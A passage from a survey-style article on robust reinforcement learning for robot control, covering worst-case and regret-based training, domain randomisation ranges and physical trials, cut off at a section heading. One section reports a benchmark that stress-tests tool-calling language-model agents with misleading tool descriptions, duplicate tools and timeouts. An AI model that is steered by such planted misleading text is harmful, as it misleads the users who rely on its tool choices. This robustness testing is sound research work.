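*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) stayed closer to the robust Bellman equation. The robot acts only in the nominal simulator. After each step, the method computes where the same action would have led in each of three simulators, for example with different pole lengths, and uses the lowest estimated value. This makes the uncertainty set rectangular, so the calculation can use a long pole at one step and a short one at the next.

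The robust policies did better than ordinary ones in all nine simulated tasks under three perturbations they had not trained on. A version that averaged over the three simulators instead of taking the minimum did so in eight. For a balanced pole and a swinging pendulum, the robust policies stayed competitive in the nominal environment and clearly beat domain randomisation over the same three simulators. The ordinary policy still did worse than the robust one when given three times as many training runs.

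The design of the tests favoured the worst-case method. The nominal simulator was normally the mildest of the three used in training, and the test conditions lay beyond the most extreme one. If the longest pole is the hardest to balance, worst-case training concentrates on the simulator closest to the test, while averaging gives it only a third of the weight. When Mankowitz and colleagues moved the nominal simulator closer to the test conditions, the ordinary policy improved, though the robust one still did at least as well. For a pendulum tested at lengths of 1.5 to 1.7 metres, performance also improved as they raised the longest training length from 1.2 metres towards those values.

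### An alternative to searching for the adversary

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, object that searches of this kind can miss the worst environment, because it may lie between the sampled ones. They use the dual formula for Kullback–Leibler sets, which replaces the search over environments with a search over one number, λ. A network predicts the best λ in each situation, and the method then gives more weight to next states with low values. It also gives more weight to simulators that the current policy handles badly.

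A poor prediction of λ tends to make this method's estimate too cautious, because the dual formula takes the maximum over λ and any other λ gives a value at or below the true worst case. A poor adversary, by contrast, makes the estimate too optimistic. The formula is also nearly flat near the best λ, and Kim and Sreenath prove that the resulting error grows only with the square of the prediction error. Both results require exact averages, but the method estimates those averages from a few samples and a learned value function.

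The formula also shows that a plain minimum is severe. Taking the lowest value among three equally likely next states, as in Mankowitz's experiments, corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler radius of log 3, or about 1.1.

Kim and Sreenath report that their method beat earlier robust methods, including under dynamics outside the training range. They also write that its robustness extends beyond the sampled simulators. But its formula can only reweight next states that those simulators produce, so it cannot account for an effect that all of them leave out.

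Adversary networks remain hard to train. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the policy, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Some researchers have added stability conditions from control theory, which require extra tuning and computation. Others let the adversary alter only the robot's own actions. This limits the adversary's influence, but the method suits motor errors better than lasting changes in the dynamics, such as a heavier body.

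The broadest comparison so far suggests that the gains are modest. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 robust methods, including Pinto's and domain randomisation, under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. The type of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, so an engineer can't assume that a method designed for changed dynamics will be the best one for a robot with a different mass.

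### Regret and proxy goals

As in the earlier sheet-ice example, the worst-case objective can't separate policies when one environment is hopeless for all of them. Regret avoids this problem because the best available return in a hopeless environment is also zero. Every policy therefore has zero regret there, and an adversary that maximises regret has to choose a different environment.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used this property against a different kind of failure. A simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. The mouse may learn a *proxy goal*, going to the corner, instead of going to the cheese. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a policy remains capable in new environments but pursues a proxy goal like this one. The physics is the same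 in training and deployment, but mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare in training and common in deployment. If reaching the cheese is worth 1, the returns are as follows.

| Policy | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese walled off | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training for the best average return may not distinguish between the two policies. If a share α of the training mazes have reachable cheese away from the corner, the corner policy's average return is α below the best. An optimiser that stops within ε of the best average may therefore produce the corner policy whenever α is at most ε. If 90% of the mazes in deployment have reachable cheese away from the corner, that policy's average return there is 0.9 below the best.

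Minimising the largest regret rules this out. The mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can be best in every maze, and the smallest possible value of the largest regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes, so nobody needs to know in advance how often each maze will occur. If the policy can't see everything that matters, the minimum may be above zero. The robot with two gaits couldn't see whether the floor was slippery, and its best choice had a largest regret of 3.

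The experiments compared domain randomisation with two methods that approximate this objective. One stores mazes with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes random edits to the stored mazes. Both need an estimate of the best possible return in each maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues either computed that return exactly or used the highest return any run had achieved there.

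With domain randomisation, the mouse ignored the cheese unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and training with editing and exact regret worked even at one maze in 100,000. Regret-based training took about twice as long, but training for longer did not close the gap for domain randomisation. In a related task, the cheese usually lies on a dish. When few training mazes had the cheese off the dish, domain randomisation still misgeneralised after 1.5 billion steps at shares where most regret-based methods had succeeded within 200 million.

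Abdel Sadek and colleagues also modified the same methods to seek mazes with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. In most of these runs, about 80% of the stored mazes had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The resulting policies failed even with the cheese in the corner, probably because they had almost never received a reward to learn from.

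The advantage of regret depends on a good estimate of the best possible return. In a harder task, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training mazes usually have few keys and many chests, and deployment reverses this, so a policy that has learned to pursue keys for their own sake collects more than it can use. The editing method did worse than domain randomisation when it used estimated regret, but succeeded when regret was calculated from the exact best return. If no run has yet done well in a maze, the highest recorded return is low and the estimated regret is close to zero, so the method cannot distinguish a difficult maze from an impossible one.

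Regret-based training also needs access to environments that reveal the failure. When the cheese was in the corner of every training maze and the edits couldn't move it, the regret-based methods failed too. Once the edits could put the cheese anywhere, the mouse learned to go to it. The researchers had to know that the cheese's position might change, and the reward had to be correct in mazes that ordinary training would never have produced.

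## Simulation experiments that widen the training conditions

Most roboticists train with domain randomisation instead of searching for the worst simulator, and they widen the parameter ranges if they expect a large mismatch. A wider range is more likely to include the real robot, but the policy then has to learn to control many more robots, most of them unlike the real one. Experimenters can measure this trade-off by training policies on ranges of different widths and comparing them in the same test simulators.

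### Five training ranges and two tests

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with three learning algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, such as walking, hopping, swinging up a pendulum and spinning an object with a finger. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from recent runs of the current policy, here in 2,048 simulators at once. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also reuses stored transitions from earlier policies. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the dynamics and plans ahead with it. Roboticists usually pair randomisation with PPO, and one possible reason was that the other two perform badly under varied training conditions.

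Each simulator multiplies five physical properties by random factors.

| Range | Mass | Joint damping | Actuator strength | Friction | Link length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.70 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |
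| Shifted test | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.50–2.00 | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

The fifth level, nominal training, fixes every factor at 1. The near-nominal test draws its factors from the narrow ranges, and the shifted test draws them from the bands in the last row. Each test uses 15 simulators, the same ones for every policy, with ten runs in each.

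The near-nominal test therefore lies inside all four randomised ranges. The shifted test lies outside the narrow range, barely overlaps the moderate range, and lies inside the broad and extensive ranges. If the five factors are independent and uniform, only about 1% of shifted simulators have all five factors inside the moderate range.

In the near-nominal test, narrow randomisation often beat nominal training, and widening the range sometimes reduced the improvement. This is expected because the narrow range matches the test. If training always found the policy with the highest average return over its training range, no other range could give a higher average return on this test.

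The shifted test is more informative. The broad and extensive training ranges included all of its conditions, yet policies trained on them didn't consistently beat those trained on the narrow or moderate ranges. On the finger-spinning task, narrow randomisation gave strong results with all three algorithms, even though every shifted simulator lay outside the narrow range. Randomisation greatly improved SAC on two walking-robot tasks, but broader ranges lowered the return for several other combinations of task and algorithm. No algorithm consistently benefited more than the others.

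Hamed and colleagues tested only the best training run for each setting, and their plots show the spread across test simulators rather than across training runs. A lucky run could therefore change which range looks best on a given task. Variation between runs could also hide a small benefit from coverage, but a large, consistent benefit should have been visible across 18 tasks.

### Why a wider range may not help

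Hamed and colleagues suggest that varied dynamics make the learning problem harder and leave less experience for each part of the range. The second effect can be calculated from the share of training simulators that fall inside each test's ranges. If the factors are independent and uniform, the shares are as follows.

| Training range | Inside the near-nominal ranges | Inside the shifted ranges |
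|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.2% |
| Broad | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.16% | 0.19% |

When training uses the extensive range, only about one simulator in 500 resembles those in the shifted test. The policy also learns from simulators with nearby settings, so more than that share of its training is relevant, but most of its training is still on robots that appear in neither test.

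In one experiment, *AffordSim* (2026) trained robot arms on simulated demonstrations of putting a banana on a plate. The number of demonstrations grew with the area in which the banana might lie, so they did not become sparser as the area widened. On the real arm, the banana always lay within a 10-centimetre window. Across four kinds of policy, 7 out of 40 trials succeeded after training with the same window, 12 out of 40 with a 20-centimetre window, and 11 out of 40 with a 30-centimetre window. Training beyond the deployment range seems to have helped up to a point, although 40 trials are too few to distinguish 12 successes from 11.

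Another possible cause is that the policy becomes a cautious compromise. In their standard forms, the three algorithms choose actions from the current observation, which may not reveal the robot's mass or friction. The policy then has to treat light and heavy robots alike, which can reduce performance even if training finds the policy with the best average. In the earlier linear example, averaging over the plausible systems raised the cost under the nominal model from 43.9 to 60.6, with no error in the optimisation.

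Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that a policy trained across a wide range of conditions may favour actions that are safe across the whole range, and so act conservatively even on the nominal robot. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists harder learning and more conservative policies as drawbacks of a wide range.

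Cha and colleagues measured the trade-off for their humanoid with three ranges of training conditions. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the intermediate one and 0.27 with the wide one. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The team had tuned the intermediate range to balance robustness against accuracy, which partly explains why it did best. The experiment still shows that a range can be too narrow or too wide, and here the narrow range was worse.

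Wide ranges can also include robots that nobody would build. Hamed and colleagues' extensive range allows a robot with 1.8 times the nominal mass and half the nominal actuator strength, which gives it 28% of the nominal strength-to-mass ratio. Another robot in the range can have 3.2 times the nominal ratio. The ratio therefore varies by a factor of more than eleven, although mass and strength each vary by a factor of less than four. A hopping robot at the weak end may be unable to leave the ground under any policy, in which case a policy learns very little from training on it. Lee adds that inconsistent combinations can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter on real robots.

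The three causes call for different remedies. If learning is too hard, more training should help. A clear sign of this is a randomised policy that scores below an ordinary one on the range the randomised policy was trained on, as happened with the half-cheetah in Vinitsky's experiments. If the policy is a compromise, memory should help more than longer training, because it lets the policy identify the robot it is controlling. If the cause is implausible robots, removing them should help, even if each parameter keeps its full range. Hamed and colleagues' comparison doesn't distinguish between these causes.

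Lee recommends measuring the important dynamics first, then randomising only the remaining uncertainty and including plausible dependencies between parameters. The recommendations come from lecture notes, which include no experiment to test them.

### When robustness costs little

Randomising the simulation can reduce reward during training only slightly when few parameters vary. In an experiment in *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balanced an inverted pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10%. The randomised policy's reward during training was 7% lower than that of a policy trained with fixed parameters (398 compared with 428), but its average score over 1,000 test runs with varied dynamics was higher (643 compared with 440).

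Some of its lead may come from better learning rather than robustness. The fixed policy scored about as well under varied dynamics as it had in training, so a 10% variation seems to have done it little harm. The comparison is rough, because training scores usually include exploratory actions.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence from policies that choose both a control input and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals save computation and communication but leave more time for errors to grow. Before each action, a safety layer uses a linear model with the nominal mass to predict the next tilt angle. If the predicted angle exceeds a threshold, the layer substitutes an LQR controller's action and the shortest interval. Engineers call this *run-time assurance*.

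The researchers trained some policies at the nominal mass and others with the mass drawn from 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal. They tested both kinds at 0.7, 1 and 1.3 times nominal. The table gives the share of steps on which the safety layer intervened, and the average interval at nominal mass.

| System | Training mass | Interventions at 0.7 | Interventions at 1 | Interventions at 1.3 | Interval at 1, seconds |
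|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Fixed | 30.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 0.396 |
| Pendulum | Randomised | 0% | 0.04% | 6.4% | 0.389 |
| Pole on a cart | Fixed | 13.9% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.317 |
| Pole on a cart | Randomised | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 0.319 |
| Planar quadrotor | Fixed | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.14% | 0.290 |
| Planar quadrotor | Randomised | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.290 |
| 3D quadrotor | Fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.302 |
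| 3D quadrotor | Randomised | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.276 |

Randomisation removed the interventions on the light pendulum and nearly all of those on the light pole and cart. A light pendulum is difficult because the same torque accelerates it 43% more than the nominal model predicts. Randomisation didn't help the heavy pendulum, where interventions rose slightly, by an amount well within the spread between test runs. The nominal interval fell by less than 2% for the pendulum and hardly changed for the cart.

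The planar quadrotor had almost no trouble without randomisation. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to its wider safety margin. A simpler explanation, suggested by their equations, is that a change in mass alone barely affects the tilt angle that the safety layer monitors, because tilt depends on the turning force and the moment of inertia. The 3D quadrotor also coped without randomisation. Its randomised policy had a 9% shorter interval, but each policy was trained only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

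Randomisation probably reduced performance only slightly on the pendulum and cart partly because just one parameter varied. More than a third of the randomised training runs used a mass within 15% of nominal, whereas only 2.7% of Hamed and colleagues' broad simulators had all five properties within the narrow ranges. The safety layer kept every run stable even when the fixed policy was tested with an unfamiliar mass, so randomisation reduced the need for the layer to intervene rather than the number of crashes.

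### Disturbances during training and disturbances at test

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty tasks for testing robustness, including tasks for robot hands, humanoids and groups of cooperating robots. A researcher can disturb the policy's observations and rewards, its actions, or the environment. The disturbance can be random noise, an adversary's choice, or a change to the robot's body or surroundings, though not every task supports every kind.

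Researchers can apply a disturbance during both training and testing, or only during testing. Applying it during both measures how well an algorithm learns under the disturbance. Applying it only during testing measures how well a trained policy withstands a disturbance that was absent from its training, which is closer to an unforeseen change in deployment.

Gu and colleagues tested PPO on the half-cheetah with random noise added to its observations or actions. The return fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell more when the noise was present only at test time. SAC also performed worse under noise. In another test, a large language model acted as the adversary for a simulated ant. The model received the robot's state and reward and returned a false state, which lowered PPO's return more than uniform noise from the same range.

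Algorithms designed for robustness had mixed results. One designed for changing dynamics did much worse on the ant when the wind varied and gravity ranged from one to two times its normal strength, and it also did worse on a hopper whose torso and foot changed length. Three others learned to open a door or lift an object while two features of the scene, such as the object's position and colour, changed together. The most stable of the three was built to resist misleading correlations, so these tests suited it. An algorithm that trains against a learned adversary did less well.

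Two algorithms for tasks with safety limits also responded differently to noise, which quickly degraded one but improved the other's performance when added during training. Some disturbance can evidently help an algorithm learn, as Pinto's adversaries seem to have done.

These experiments can't show whether robust algorithms beat standard ones, because the two groups faced different tasks and disturbances. (The *RobustRLlib* comparison did test them together, and found modest gains.) The robust algorithms also encountered their disturbances during training, so the results don't show how they would handle new ones. Unlike Hamed's group, Gu and colleagues did not vary the width of the training range while keeping the test fixed. Most results rest on three to five training runs.

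### Language-model agents that use tools

Domain randomisation can be used without a physical system. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language models that call software tools. The model reads a request and a list of available tools, then outputs a tool's name and its arguments. The benchmark has 199 such tasks and 22 kinds of perturbation, many based on faults that software developers reported.

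The researchers took an existing reinforcement-learning recipe for a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean training examples with perturbed ones, changing nothing else. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for each group of perturbations.

| Perturbation | Example | Clean training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Typing errors in the request | 2.0 | 0.9 |
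| Actions | A second tool with the same name but wrong arguments | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Rewards | Misleading text about a tool's cost or speed | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Run-time errors | The first call times out | 31.5 | 23.1 |

The "reward" perturbations change the text that the model uses to choose between tools, not the training reward. Randomised training reduced the loss of accuracy from these perturbations by 11.9 points. Accuracy on unperturbed tasks did not drop: it was 63.8% with clean training and 64.3% with randomised training. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, however, so the experiment could have missed a small drop.

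The loss from run-time errors fell by 8.4 points even though the training data contained no such errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater persistence. With clean training, the model failed 808 of these tests, and in 380 of those failures it gave up without making another call. With randomised training, it failed 702 and gave up in about 240. Failures from wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, so some of the extra attempts failed.

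The scoring gives a model full credit for trying again with the correct tool after its first call fails, even if the error was a denied permission. In practice, repeating a call seldom fixes a missing permission, so the gain may be smaller in deployment.

Performance under the action perturbations didn't improve. Zhou and colleagues suspect that telling apart two tools with the same name depends on the model's capacity rather than its training data. The evidence from larger models is mixed. The three models with 32 billion parameters ranged from a 1-point gain to a 12-point loss, all better than the small model, but OpenAI's o4-mini lost 15.7 points.

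A further experiment tested whether training on some kinds of perturbation improves accuracy under a kind not seen in training. Accuracy under reward perturbations was 18.8% after training without perturbations. Training on only observation and action perturbations raised it to 23.0%, and including reward perturbations in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. Roughly a third of the gain therefore did not require training on reward perturbations.

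The training results come from one small model and from tasks that need only one correct call. None of the 21 models in the wider comparison is a frontier model of late 2026, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in current systems.

### Tests inside and outside the training range

A test that draws its conditions from the training range automatically satisfies the membership assumption behind the theorems on domain randomisation. Haroon and colleagues' mass tests do this, as does the near-nominal test for all of Hamed and colleagues' randomised policies. A good result on such a test shows that training worked across the range, but not that the range contains the real robot.

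Tests outside the training range are harder to interpret because conditions can differ from training in many ways. The shifted simulators test the narrow policies at values of the same five parameters beyond those used in training. Run-time errors are a new kind of event for a language model. Cha and colleagues also introduced a new effect when they added springs to their humanoid's joints, and all three policies failed. A policy may transfer when a response it has already learned still works, such as retrying after a temporary error. Stiff springs require different joint torques, which the humanoid's policies had not needed in training.

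Simulated shifts are controlled and repeatable, but the experimenter picks them, so the share of tests a policy passes is not its probability of success in deployment. Adjusting the training range after seeing the test results also makes the test less independent of training.

Even a well-defined test range is hard to cover. In the shifted test, each of the five properties can be either low or high, which gives 32 combinations, and 15 simulators cover at most 15 of them. A policy that succeeds in 15 randomly drawn simulators could still fail in up to 18% of the range, at 95% confidence. The failures might all come from one combination, such as a heavy robot with weak motors.

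Hamed and colleagues also ran all their simulators on the same physics engine, and they propose repeating the tests in a different simulator before moving to physical robots. This would reveal policies that depend on one engine's way of calculating contact forces, but not an error that both engines share, such as treating flexible links as rigid.

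## Trials on physical machines and records of deployed systems

Hamed and colleagues tested only in simulation. Other groups have tested policies trained with randomisation on physical robot arms, robot hands and legged robots, often with only ten to thirty trials per policy. Some also removed parts of the randomisation to find out which parts mattered.

### A robot arm that pushes a puck

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained policies in simulation to push a puck to a random target on a table, then ran them on a physical arm. Each simulated run used new random values for 95 parameters. For example, the mass of each arm segment varied from a quarter to four times its default value, and the damping of each joint from a fifth to twenty times. The researchers did little to calibrate the simulator, and the joints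 of the real and simulated arms followed clearly different paths when given the same target movements.

| Randomisation in training | Policy's memory | Success in simulation | Success on the arm | Runs on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | Recurrent network | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| All parameters | Last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| All parameters | None | 83% | 67% | 12 |
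| Nothing | None | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| All but the masses of the arm segments | Recurrent network | – | 64% | 22 |
| All but the puck's friction | Recurrent network | – | 48% | 27 |
| All but the time between actions | Recurrent network | – | 29% | 17 |
| All but sensor noise | Recurrent network | – | 25% | 12 |

Comparing the two policies without memory isolates the effect of randomisation. The policy trained with randomisation succeeded in 8 of 12 runs and the one trained without it in 0 of 10, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage of a recurrent network over no memory is less certain, because two equally good policies would produce a gap that large in the recurrent network's favour about one time in ten.

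For this arm, the most important properties to randomise were timing and sensor noise, which an engineer would have left out by randomising only obvious mechanical properties such as mass.

Peng and colleagues also stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which lowered its friction and changed how it touched the table. The policy still succeeded 91% of the time. The friction was probably still within the training range of 0.1 to 5, but none of the training simulations included a bag that crumples.

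### A robot hand that turns a block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a team at OpenAI tried a harder task, getting a five-fingered hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. The team ran each policy ten times and interleaved the trials, in case the hand changed during the experiment.

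| Randomisation in training | Mean targets reached | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 18.8 | 13 |
| Everything except sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Everything except physical parameters | 3.5 | 2 |
| Everything except effects missing from the basic simulator | 3.5 | 2 |
| Nothing | 1.1 | 0 |

Results from ten trials of the fully randomised policy ranged from 1 to 50 targets, so the small difference in the second row may be due to chance. The motion-capture system that tracked the block had very little noise. When the team tracked the block with cameras instead, leaving sensor noise out of training cut the median from 11.5 targets to 3.5.

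Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of computing) without randomisation and 100 years (50 hours) with it. Even with randomisation, the policy's median was 50 in simulation and 13 on the hand. Some failures came from details that the simulator lacked, such as a screw hole that sometimes caught the block's edge. The hand managed only a few rotations of a sphere, perhaps because the team had not randomised any parameters for rolling.

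Memory seems to have helped here too. A policy without it reached a median of 3.5 targets, though the team tested it at a different time. After the recurrent network had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its internal state correctly indicated whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

### The same policy a year later

The team used the same hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), with a new method called automatic domain randomisation. The method starts with a single simulator and widens the parameter ranges as the policy succeeds. The team first compared it with the 2018 method on the block task, again with ten trials per policy.

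| Policy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, 2018 results | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, 2018 ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The robot hand and the simulator had changed since 2018, but the policy had not. The team had manually tuned its ranges to suit the 2018 hardware, and a year later those ranges no longer suited the hardware in use.

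The third and fourth policies differ only in their training ranges. They scored almost the same in simulation, but one reached five times as many targets as the other on the real hand. The simulated test used the 2018 ranges, so it favoured the policy trained on them and could not show that the other was better on the real hand.

Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking for this problem with the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, the ordinary correlation between several policies' scores in simulation and on the real machine. The seven policies that OpenAI tested in 2019 give a coefficient of about 0.69. The best and worst policies were the same in simulation and on the real machine, but the simulation score was misleading for the policy with the 2018 ranges.

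Wider ranges improved the hand's performance but brought no consistent benefit in Hamed and colleagues' simulations. The hand's policies had memory, and their ranges widened gradually. When OpenAI's team trained new policies on fixed ranges from the start, the widest ranges took longest to learn, which suggests that widening the ranges gradually makes learning somewhat easier. The policies with the best results also had the longest training and the most computing power, so the table doesn't show how much width alone contributed.

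The hand had to complete 43 rotations and flips to undo a full scramble of the Rubik's cube. The best policy did this in 2 of 10 trials using a cube with built-in sensors, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. It failed in all ten trials with cameras alone. The team had trained it for months on the equivalent of roughly 13,000 years of experience.

Randomising the training images made the camera system less accurate in simulation but much more accurate in reality. A network trained without randomisation misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

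### Legged robots on vinyl and on a slope

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) took about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card to train a four-legged Unitree Go2 to walk. They compared two policies on a wet vinyl sheet, alternating them for ten runs each. Both had trained with varied masses, lengths and centres of mass. One had also trained with friction coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0, while the other had trained only at 1.0. The robot fell three times with the policy trained at fixed friction and never with the other.

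That result points in the expected direction but is weak. If the two policies were equally good, all three falls in 20 runs would occur with the same policy about one time in five. The two policies were hard to tell apart on carpet. Naik and colleagues don't give the friction of the wet vinyl, so it is unclear whether it was within the training range.

A second experiment, on the side of a slope in an artificial lunar landscape, gave a much clearer result. A policy trained without randomisation fell in nine of ten runs. The policy trained with varied friction fell in only some runs, even though it had never trained on a slope. A policy trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees didn't fall, but it sometimes stopped halfway. Naik and colleagues suggest that it had learned to avoid the penalty for falling. Critics of wide ranges warn about this kind of caution, which would not show up in a count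 of falls. On flat ground in the same facility, the policy without randomisation walked about as well as the other two.

Each of these policies came from a single training run. The slope trial is therefore convincing evidence that one policy was better than another, but weaker evidence that its training method was better.

### A cart-pole that needed less randomisation

Xu and Tran trained policies to swing a pendulum up from rest by moving the cart it is hinged to. Their first policy, trained without randomisation, worked in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the motor so violently that a plastic wheel broke within two seconds. They then added a filter to smooth the commands and varied the motor and pendulum parameters during training, gradually widening the ranges from zero.

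| Parameters varied | Simulated swing-ups that succeeded under the heaviest noise | Physical cart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 and 83 of 100 (two policies) | Failed |
| Three, by up to 5% | 100 of 100 | Succeeded |
| Four, by up to 10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| All, by up to 10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |

Only the last column comes from hardware. The successful policy typically took 15 to 40 seconds to get the real pendulum stably upright, whereas simulated pendulums came close to upright in about two seconds. Xu and Tran don't count the physical attempts, so the success rate on hardware is unknown.

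They suggest that the wider sets were unrealistic for a laboratory machine that stays close to its nominal model. The number of parameters and the width of their ranges changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But it does show that a narrow set can be better on hardware, and that policies with success rates above 80% in simulation can fail completely there. A separate policy for keeping the pendulum upright needed no randomisation and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees.

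### Adversaries on a humanoid

Pinto's, Vinitsky's and Dong's groups all compared adversarial training methods in simulation. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, tested adversarial training on a physical Unitree G1. Their adversary can falsify the robot's observations and alter its commands, within limits, but is penalised for every step on which it does so. It therefore learns to attack only when the robot is vulnerable. The researchers argue that a policy can easily detect a constant attack and responds by becoming cautious all the time instead of correcting its weaknesses.

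Zhang and colleagues report that the robot crossed difficult terrain and followed agile whole-body movements more reliably after adversarial training. This is evidence that a policy trained this way can work on hardware. To test whether it beats plain randomisation, researchers would need to train several policies with each method for the same amount of time, interleave their trials on the robot, and count the failures.

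The strength of the adversary is also hard to set for a real machine. *LiRA* (2024) argues that nobody can choose the right maximum disturbance in advance, because its effect on performance is nonlinear and varies with the situation.

### Measuring the machine to narrow the set

Roboticists rarely rely on randomisation alone. They also use *system identification*, which means measuring the machine's parameters or adjusting the simulator until its movements match recorded ones. This narrows the range of parameters a policy has to handle. In the earlier linear example, the data placed the coefficient a between 0.95 and 1.07, and the worst-case design's cost was 7% higher than the best controller's. If further measurements narrowed the range to between 1.04 and 1.06, the difference would fall to about 2%.

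Measurement can't correct a simulator whose equations have the wrong form, so engineers fit a *residual model*, a network that learns the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the machine does. Aljalbout and colleagues describe residual models that correct the aerodynamic forces on a fast quadrotor and the simulation of a soft arm. Other versions leave the simulator unchanged and adjust the commands to the real machine so that it moves as the simulated one would. A residual model centres the uncertainty set on dynamics that no choice of mass or friction could reproduce, but it is reliable only near the recorded movements.

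The *offline replay error* is one way to check the result. The engineer records a run on the real machine, feeds the same actions to the simulator, and averages the squared distance between the two state sequences. If no parameters in the training range reduce the error to the level of the sensor noise, the real machine is probably outside the set. For an unstable machine, the error can be large even when the parameters are nearly right, because a tiny initial difference grows during the replay. A controller can also succeed on the real machine despite a large error, as it did on Peng's poorly calibrated arm.

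Some policies adapt while they run. In *rapid motor adaptation*, a network learns in simulation to summarise conditions such as friction and payload from their true values. On the real robot, the policy infers that summary from recent movements. The range of possible floors stays as wide, but after a few seconds the policy only has to cope with those consistent with the robot's recent movements. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025), policies trained over wide ranges of conditions without a history of observations, or without a network to estimate the robot's state, failed to perform consistently.

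A policy can also be adapted by training it further. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) addresses large changes, such as a heavy payload or worn hardware, that fall outside any range used in training. The researchers recorded a real two-legged robot under several policies, fitted a model of its dynamics to the recordings, and trained further in that model. *SHOES* (2026) instead continues training on a physical legged robot, starting from a policy that can already walk. Exploration on a real machine can damage it, so *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) adds safety limits while the policy adapts.

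Many teams do something simpler and change the training ranges after watching the robot. *HuMBLE* (2026) found that its humanoid's ankles were too stiff on first deployment and added rough ground to the simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues include this step in their general recipe for transfer. This is sensible engineering, but the final trial is not an independent test, because earlier trials on the same robot shaped the training.

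Published ranges can also differ from the ones the program used. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) reports a cube's mass and friction as fixed because its code drew random values for both but overwrote them before they took effect. Someone who read only the code's settings would have wrongly concluded that the policy was trained on varied masses and frictions.

### How little a short trial proves

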